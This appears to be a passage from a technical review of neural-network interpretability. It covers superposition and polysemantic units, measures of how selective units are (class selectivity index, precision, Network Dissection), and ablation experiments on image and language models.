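The energy argument assumes that there are enough units for all the variables. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when there aren't. They trained very small networks on artificial inputs, so they knew the features in advance. Each feature xᵢ is absent, with value 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

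h = Wx  
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a task depends on feature i. Column i of W is the direction that represents that feature.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it keeps depends on how sparse the features are. If they are nearly always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

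In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only one feature is present, at value 1, the network's readings before the bias and ReLU are:

| Reading for | Value |
|---|---|
| The feature that is present | 1 |
| Each of its two neighbours | cos 72° = 0.31 |
| Each of the other two | cos 144° = −0.81 |

ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A negative bias can also remove the overlap of 0.31, but it lowers the correct reading too, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network outputs 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. However, it then outputs only 0.28 for a feature with value 0.5, and 0 for any feature below 0.31. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had a slight negative bias.

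Features interfere more when two are present at once. If two features that aren't neighbours are both present at value 1, and the directions again have length 1, each gets a reading of only 0.19. The absent feature between them gets 0.62, so the output is wrong. This matters less when features are rare. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. If each is present 5% of the time, the share falls to 10%.

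The ReLU is essential because a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ReLU and linear decoders in the simplest case, where two features share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

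Which features a layer represents thus depends on both the task, which determines each feature's importance, and the input statistics, which determine its sparsity. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented, and changing the penalty on weights changed the amount of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions, but still fails to represent others.

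The pentagon isn't evidence about single units, because nothing in that network acts on the two hidden numbers separately, and one could rotate them freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features of decreasing importance and five units. When features were present at least half the time, each unit represented one feature. When they were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit, and the other two units shared the next three features. At 4% or below, each feature used a different pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so each unit helped represent four features.

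These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained at each sparsity level, although typical networks were often similar. The networks only had to reproduce their input, so the hidden ReLU didn't help them, and with a hidden bias they would have avoided its effect altogether. Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. They did show that the same training method can produce both single-feature and polysemantic units, even in the same layer.

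### Superposition without polysemantic units, and the reverse

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when they observe it responding strongly to several patterns that seem unrelated. One possible explanation is superposition, which concerns the layer as a whole. Shi and colleagues define superposition as features having overlapping directions while a decoder can still recover each feature.

Units can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features in a two-unit layer have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units, both units respond to both features, yet a single rotation gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for five features in two dimensions. Superposition can also exist where there are no meaningful units to inspect, as in the pentagon network. In a layer that does have meaningful units, having more features than units forces some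 units to take part in representing several features.

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a case where the computation itself calls for mixing. A network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

and approximating each square with several ReLU units. These units respond to the sum or the difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time would find that both affect the same unit and might call it polysemantic, although there are only two variables to represent. One could equally say that the sum and the difference are the natural features here.

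Sometimes a unit detects one feature but appears to the observer to detect several. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a unit that tracks entropy. The unit responds to warmth and to two gases mixing, so it seems to that person to have two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar confound in language models, where inputs that seem to show a unit responding to several concepts may share a word form. A unit that fires for river banks and savings banks, for instance, may be detecting the word "bank".

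According to the essay, superposition still probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemantic units. But counting such units doesn't measure superposition, and methods that only find a better rotation can't undo it.

### Sharing by accident

Units can also become polysemantic even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and propose it as an additional cause, compatible with superposition.

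Their toy network resembles the one that produced the pentagon, but it has at least as many hidden units as features, and its training penalizes the absolute size of activations. The weights start small and random. For each feature, the penalty shrinks weights below a threshold, while the benefit of representing the feature makes weights above it grow. Eventually one unit represents the whole feature, usually the one whose weight was largest at the start.

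Two features can have the same winner. With m units, the probability is 1/m for any given pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them has to move. If the signs are opposite, the unit goes positive for one feature and negative for the other. The output ReLU removes the negative reading, so neither feature disturbs the other and nothing in training separates them. Half of all collisions are of this kind. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

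n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experimental results over that range of widths matched the formula fairly closely.

The experiment shows that polysemantic units are possible even without a shortage of units, but their number in a trained image or language network could be quite different. Each training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a unit never caused errors on inputs with two features. The hidden units could also respond negatively to a feature. A ReLU on the hidden layer would set that response to zero, and the network would lose the feature.

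### Blends that cannot be separated

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues start from a different problem, which is that a system with short-term memory has to keep several things active at once. If each thing is a pattern over the same units, the patterns add up. Suppose four units represent "cat" as 1100, "dog" as 0011, "sun" as 1010 and "map" as 0101. Then "cat" and "dog" together give 1111, and so do "sun" and "map", so you can't tell from the combined pattern which words produced it. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe, and it also happens in the pentagon when two features are present. If each word has its own unit, every combination is distinct.

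In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers and colleagues (2014) argue that some cells in the cortex are so selective partly because this lets the brain hold several things at once without confusing them. When they trained a network to hold several words at once, it learned units for single letters and words, and it learned more of these units as the number of words held at once increased.

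Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, report that their memory networks developed highly selective units when they succeeded in recalling new words. Many modellers would expect less selective units in a system that has to deal with new inputs. The usual argument for distributed codes is that overlapping patterns let a network treat a new word like the similar words it already knows. The paper also distinguishes selectivity from sparseness, since each of the few units active in a sparse code may respond to many different inputs.

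The argument is strongest for small layers and many simultaneous features. In a wide layer, a blend of a few patterns need not be ambiguous. Shi and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With a suitable code, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can succeed when the width is proportional to the number of features present at once, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that works for every combination needs a width nearly proportional to the square of that number. Whether a blend is ambiguous therefore depends on the decoder, and a single later unit, which computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, can't carry out such a search.

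Mixing features in one unit can also make later computation easier. Suppose a later unit has to signal that exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. No weighted sum of a unit for A and a unit for B can do this, but adding a third unit that responds only when both are present makes it possible, since A + B − 2(A and B) is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Neuroscientists call responses to combinations of variables mixed selectivity, and one prominent explanation is that they let simple read-outs compute complicated functions. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixed selectivity may suit well-practised tasks with a few familiar situations, while separate units suit tasks that require new combinations of familiar variables.

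### Superposition and sparse coding in neuroscience

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, connect these ideas to the older theory of sparse coding. First, results on identifiability, which concern when data determine a model's hidden variables, show that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing. Compressed sensing then gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing. Finally, tests based on people's behaviour assess whether the recovered features match concepts that people recognise.

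A network that has learned the right features up to a linear mixing may still spread each one over many units. On this view, Olshausen and Field's method for finding the causes of an image patch can also find a layer's features when applied to the layer's activations instead of pixels.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in convolutional networks (weighted combinations of units) that were more intuitively meaningful than single units. Their conclusions largely carried over to three sets of recordings from visual brain areas. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activations with a few items from a large learned dictionary.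 Replacing units with these items typically made image networks match one another and brain recordings more closely.

Neither result by itself shows that the brain uses superposition. Meaningful directions that differ from the units would also appear if a layer had few features and had merely rotated them. The recovered features also call for caution. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and others in which some sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

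### Different predictions for a layer

The proposed causes can operate in the same layer, but they predict different patterns of sharing and different responses to changes in training:

| Cause | Which features share a unit | What should reduce sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Price of activity | Those whose extreme values don't occur in every combination | Adding the missing combinations to the training data |
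| Shortage of units | Sparse ones, especially those that seldom occur together | Adding units, or making the features more common |
| Accident | Those that happened to start with the same strongest unit | Adding units, though some sharing remains even when there are enough |
| Ambiguity of blends | Those that the network never has to hold at the same time | Making the network hold more items at once |

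Retraining a network from a new random start can help show whether features share a unit because the network has too few dimensions or by accident. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared a dimension. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, while those that always did took directions at right angles where there was room. If a shortage of dimensions causes the sharing, retraining on the same data should therefore tend to produce similar groupings, whereas accidental groupings should change.

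Varying a layer's width tests more exactly whether polysemantic units come from a shortage of units or arise by accident. With 256 equally important features, those caused by a shortage should disappear once the layer has 256 units, while accidental ones should only halve in number each time the width doubles. The test is harder to interpret in a real network, because nobody knows how many features there are, and a wider layer may represent additional features instead of giving the old ones more units.

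## Measuring how selective units are

To decide whether a unit detects one feature or several, researchers first have to measure its selectivity. They have used several measures, and the same unit can score close to the maximum on one and poorly on another.

### One unit and six scores

Suppose a dataset has 100 classes of 1,000 images each, and a unit outputs either zero or one fixed positive value. The unit fires for 300 images of its best class and 10 images of each other class, for a total of 990 images from the other 99 classes.

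Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units with the class selectivity index, and found it a poor guide to how much a network's performance depends on a unit. The index compares average activations:

index = (μ_best − μ_others) / (μ_best + μ_others)

Here μ_best is the unit's mean activation for its best class, and μ_others is its mean for all other classes. For a channel, researchers first average the activations over all positions in the image. According to *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), the index is 0 for a unit with the same average activity for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. In the example, the two means are 0.3 and 0.01 times the firing strength, so the index is 0.29/0.31, or about 0.94.

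Several other measures need an activation threshold. An image that activates the unit above the threshold is a hit if it belongs to the best class and a false alarm if it doesn't. An image of the best class that falls below the threshold is a miss. The example has 300 hits, 700 misses and 990 false alarms.

Sparseness across stimuli ignores the classes altogether. A common formula, which goes back to the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is

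S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

and r stands for the unit's responses to n images. S is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every image and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If a unit always fires at the same strength, A is simply the share of images that activate it, which is 1.29% here.

| Measure | Formula | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | (μ_best − μ_others) / (μ_best + μ_others) | 0.94 | A much higher average for one class than for the rest |
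| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 0.30 | Firing for most of the class |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 0.23 | Firing for little else |
| Informedness | recall − share of other-class images that activate the unit | 0.29 | A large gap between the two rates |
| Overlap | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.15 | Few errors of either kind |
| Sparseness | (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n) | 0.99 | Firing rarely, for anything |

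This unit misses 70% of its class, and 77% of the images that activate it belong to other classes, yet its index of 0.94 makes it look like a detector. The false alarms barely lower the index because each of the other classes contributes only a few, and the index averages these contributions instead of adding them up. With ten classes instead of 100, the index would still be 0.94, but the precision would rise from 0.23 to 0.77.

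A unit can also have a low index even though the task influenced it. The invented animal–vehicle unit from the first section has an index of only 0.38 if it fires equally for five classes out of ten.

One way to compare measures is to corrupt the labels deliberately. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a missing-labels test and an extra-labels test, and a good measure should give a lower score in both. If a random half of the images in the example's best class lose their label, recall stays at 0.30 and the index falls only to 0.93, but precision halves and the overlap drops from 0.15 to 0.09. If 1,000 random images from other classes wrongly gain the label instead, recall roughly halves and precision rises slightly. Of the six scores, only the overlap falls substantially in both cases.

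### Object units in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They gave the network no object labels. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and isolated the regions responsible. They then asked paid online workers to name a common theme and mark the images that didn't fit it. They defined a unit's precision as the share of images that fit.

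About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units appeared to detect objects, including 15 units for buildings and six for different types of lamp. Zhou and colleagues accepted that the network might also represent scenes by textures or parts.

They also tested why units appear for some objects and not others. The number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurred in a labelled set of scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most useful clue. Common objects are often useful clues too, so these figures can't fully separate the influence of the task from that of the input statistics, but the higher correlation suggests that the task matters more. The same architecture trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes of photographs include many animals, had 15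 units for dogs.

### Judging a unit by its strongest examples

Sixty images are a tiny and unusual sample of what activates a unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* reports measurements of AlexNet's units on far more images. The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and compared measures of selectivity on more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers.

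In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their 60 strongest images. But no unit cleanly separated one class from the rest. For the best unit, only 8% of the images in a class activated it more strongly than every image from other classes did.

A unit in an earlier layer shows how the measures can differ so much. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 were of monarch butterflies, and its index was 0.92. But there were 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so those 59 were 5% of the class, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gave this value were not of monarchs.

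That last figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. If a unit fired for every monarch and for just 1% of the other images, 85% of the images that activated it would still be false alarms.

The paper concludes that convolutional networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. It treats how selective a detector must be as a question of terminology, but suggests that a detector might at least need a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The unit in the worked example meets neither condition.

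This conclusion depends on treating ImageNet's classes as the objects that a unit might detect. The paper acknowledges that the butterfly unit may respond to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were a pattern of orange and black, the unit could detect the pattern reliably and still be a poor butterfly detector. Barlow also suggested that a graded response signals certainty. If so, a weak response to another insect could be a low estimate of the chance that it is a monarch, rather than a mistake. The results are therefore strong evidence against detectors for whole object classes in these layers, but much weaker evidence against detectors for simpler features.

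Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible can mislead in a similar way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random visual noise. A method that searches for the unit's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit in practice. In the AlexNet study, people judged whether sets of generated images had an object in common. At least 80% of the people saw a common object for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. Leavitt and Morcos recommend checking where any example lies in the full distribution of a unit's responses.

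### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units on a whole dataset instead of a few strong examples. Their images have labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each unit, the method has four steps:

1. Record the activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
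2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and mark the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label. Count the pixels in both regions and divide by the pixels in either, with each count summed over the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if this score, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04.

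The score is the same overlap measure as in the earlier table, but computed over pixels instead of images. Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the distinct concepts its units matched.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Some arithmetic shows how much it allows. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same area as the unit's marked region, the unit passes when just 7.7% of its region lies on the concept. That is a loose match, though still 15 times better than random placement. If a concept covers a fifth of the pixels, however, a region of 0.5% can't reach the cutoff even when all of it lies on the concept. (These figures are approximate, since the score leaves out images that have no labels of the relevant type.)

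Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing layers than for deciding what one unit detects. The study of AlexNet's units also looked at the three units from other networks with the highest overlap scores for buses. All three responded more to buses on average, but buses made up less than 75% of the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly.

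Comparisons between networks suggest that the training task affects which concepts units match. AlexNet's units matched more concepts after training on scenes than after any other task tested. Versions that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units but few object units. A version that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent the concepts a task requires, but the absence of colour from the colouring network's input explains its scarcity of colour units equally well.

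They also widened the last convolutional layer. Going from 256 to 768 units produced many more matched concepts, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. This would be expected if the 256-unit layer had too few units for the features useful to it, although the list of labels also limits how many matches the method can find.

### Rotating the units

If features lie in most directions of a layer's activations, a random mixture of units should match a concept as often as a single unit does. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they found no distinction between single units and random mixtures.

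Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the axes of the last convolutional layer in the scene-trained AlexNet, which replaced its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation loses no information, so the later layers can still use the rotated units to classify scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by retraining those layers. The network's accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

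Their paper also gives a possible explanation for the earlier negative result. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units looked highly consistent, and only the score over the whole dataset showed that the mixture matched the concept less well than the best single unit did.

The rotation test shows that single units are better places to look for nameable features than random mixtures of units, but other mixtures could be better still. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They studied the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in another that responded most similarly to a set of sentences, then measured the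 correlation between the two on new sentences.

Randomly rotating one model's axes reduced the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. The results were similar when the researchers matched units to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. However, a rotation optimised for the match did much better than the original units on every comparison. The researchers therefore call the axes "partially canonical". Single units match these features better than chance, but most of what the models represent about the features isn't aligned with single units.

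The reason units are special depends on the layer. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes it to the function *f*, since activations clustered around other directions when the researchers made *f* act along those instead. No such function acts separately on the units of the residual stream, yet their advantage over random rotations rose from 0.003 before training to an average of 0.014 by the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that one cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately.

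### From general to specific features

None of these scores measures whether a feature is useful beyond the task the network learned. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this for whole layers. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the copied layers are general, the combined network should do as well as one trained entirely on B.

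It might also do worse simply because the experiment separates layers that had adapted to each other. As a control, the researchers froze the first few layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B. Comparing the two experiments gave this pattern:

| Layers copied | Transfer to the new classes | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 or 2 | Almost perfect | None to explain |
| Up to 3, 4 or 5 | Slight loss at first, then larger | Separating layers that had adapted to each other |
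| Up to 6 or 7 | Clear loss | Features specific to the original classes |

With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. It fell by 25 points when one set contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Even then, the copied layers worked better than layers with random weights.

First-layer units generally resemble filters for edges or blobs of colour. Yosinski and colleagues note that similar units appear in networks trained on different photographs and for different purposes, including networks trained without labels. This is good evidence that the statistics of images shape these units more than the task does. The evidence is weaker for the layers above, because tasks A and B both involved classifying photographs. A feature that transfers between them could reflect what photographs have in common, or what is useful for classifying objects in general. The experiment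 also can't identify which units in a layer are specific, because the same drop in performance could come from a few highly specialised units or from slight specialisation in all of them.

### Comparing with chance and with untrained networks

A selectivity score means little unless researchers know what score to expect by chance. For example, a unit might fire at random for 1% of images. With 100 classes of 1,000 images each, an average of 10 images per class will activate it. The class with the most will typically have 18 or 19, so the unit's class selectivity index will be about 0.3. With only 20 images per class, the top class will typically have two, which gives an index of about 0.83.

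Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, built a comparison with chance into their measure. For each concept, they rank all the units by how much information their activations carry about it. If a share p of the units carry at least as much as a given unit does, that unit's surprisal for the concept is −log p. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts. If units and concepts were unrelated, a selectivity of s or more would occur with probability

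(1 − s)^(C − 1)

They applied the measure to a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records as inputs and diagnostic codes as concepts. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best pairing of a unit with a concept was statistically significant for two of the four prediction tasks. They found no "grandmother cell", a unit that responds almost exclusively to one concept. Surprisal depends only on rank, so some unit always comes first for each concept, even if that unit carries little information about the concept. One unit with the maximum possible surprisal had a selectivity of 0.30, which was not significant.

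An untrained network is a more demanding control because it has the same architecture and receives the same inputs as the trained one. Passi and colleagues found that people could match the preferred images of some channels more often than by guessing even in an untrained network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained image networks share dimensions with one another far more than expected by chance. Two networks can therefore share a feature that training did not produce.

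Without a comparison to an untrained network, a method can look informative when it isn't. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations could predict how drug-like a molecule was, using a network that generates molecules. The prediction scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the training had worked, but this test couldn't detect what the network had learned.

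The same problem affects the learned dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each dictionary item from examples, then used the description to predict which pieces of text activated the item. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for items from random networks as for items from trained ones.

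The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token, a word or part of a word, a new random input vector every time it appeared. This suggests why random networks score well. A given token normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights preserve enough of that regularity for a dictionary item to pick the token out. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens:

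H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the item's total activation that falls on token t. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers. In random ones it tended to stay low, because the items mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features among language models' own dimensions did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Average scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for their untrained counterparts, where 0.5 is chance. No untrained model produced a feature with a single coherent meaning. The only candidate from these models responded to a set of unrelated tokens that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". A feature that groups different words by meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if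 the single-word feature is easy to describe.

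## Removing units from trained networks

A unit's responses show which inputs activate it, but for the unit to be a feature detector, later layers must also use its output as evidence of the feature. Researchers test for this by ablation. They remove the unit's contribution from a trained network and measure what changes.

### Choices in an ablation experiment

The basic procedure has four steps:

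1. Measure how well the trained network does on a set of test inputs.
2. Choose a unit or a group of units, and replace its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Leave the rest of the network alone.
3. Run the same inputs through the altered network.
4. Take the difference in performance as the importance of whatever was missing.

The replacement value can be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation for some other input picked at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least damage:

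a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output for input x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are.

The choice of replacement value matters because later units respond to it. If a unit outputs 5 for every input, it carries no information, but setting it to zero changes the sum in every later unit connected to it and could ruin the network's performance. Setting it to its average changes nothing. If a unit instead outputs 0 for 90% of inputs and 10 for the rest, its average is 1, a value it never produces, and setting it to zero is less disruptive for most inputs.

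Li and Janson call the loss of the unit's information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". A spoofed network may treat the input as a different one, or end up in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the network needs the unit's information. Li and Janson compared the methods on components larger than single units in GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11% of the performance loss caused by zero, 18% of that caused by a random input's activation, and 33% of that caused by the average. Most of the apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

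Whether replacing a unit's output with zero or with its average does less damage depends on the kind of network. Morcos and colleagues found that zeros did less damage in convolutional networks, so they used zeros. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, researchers usually find that zeros do more damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream, so a missing contribution can disturb later components. Mueller, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), considers zero generally unprincipled unless it is the unit's default value. Zero is a normal output for a ReLU unit, which may be why zeros did less damage in the convolutional networks.

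Researchers also choose whether to remove one unit or many, and whether to measure performance over all inputs or separately for each class. The choice of performance measure explains much of the best-known dispute about single units.

### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on partly or completely shuffled labels. A shuffled label is unrelated to its image, so a network can learn it only by memorising.

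They then removed units in random order, setting more and more activations to zero, and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to remove a unit that accuracy depends on.

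The networks that depended most on single units had learned arbitrary pairings of images and labels, so such dependence is poor evidence that the units detect specific features.

Morcos and colleagues also removed units one at a time from networks trained on true labels, and compared each unit's class selectivity index with the resulting increase in error on test images. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective channels tended to increase error less. In the ImageNet network, highly selective channels mattered no more than unselective ones. They concluded that selective units may be unnecessary for good performance, or even harmful, and that trying to understand networks by studying such units may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the same holds for simpler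 features.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, attribute the missing link partly to comparing units across layers. Later layers tend to have more selective units, but removing units from them tends to do less damage. Four invented units show what can follow:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
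| A | Early | 0.1 | 3 points |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 4 points |
| C | Late | 0.7 | 0.5 points |
| D | Late | 0.8 | 1 point |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, the less selective ones matter most. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues tested the idea on many small networks without convolutional layers. Ranking units across the whole network gave results similar to those of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked units within each layer of ReLU networks, removing the units that carried the most information about the class generally did more damage than removing random units.

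The paradox probably doesn't explain everything. The link was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks. They had also analysed layers separately, and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation while later layers showed no relationship.

Feature selectivity may matter even where class selectivity doesn't. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective channels from early layers did more damage than removing unselective ones. An early edge detector can have a class selectivity index near zero and still be essential to recognising many classes.

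### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit removals but also measured accuracy for each class. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

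For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although it never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Among 365 classes, the one that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed will always show some loss by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they randomly rotated the layer's axes and removed one rotated axis at a time. The most affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed real units, so class information is more concentrated in the units than in arbitrary mixtures of them.

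They also removed groups of units, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, added the opposite test, which is to keep a few units and remove the rest. They used VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 scenes, and tested how well it could distinguish one class from all the others. Four of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer mattered most for ski resorts, and removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

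| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The 20 units were nearly enough to recognize this class and contributed almost nothing to recognizing the others. Results were similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by just 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the ski-resort units on training images and tested the removals on different images, so they had not just picked units that looked important by chance.

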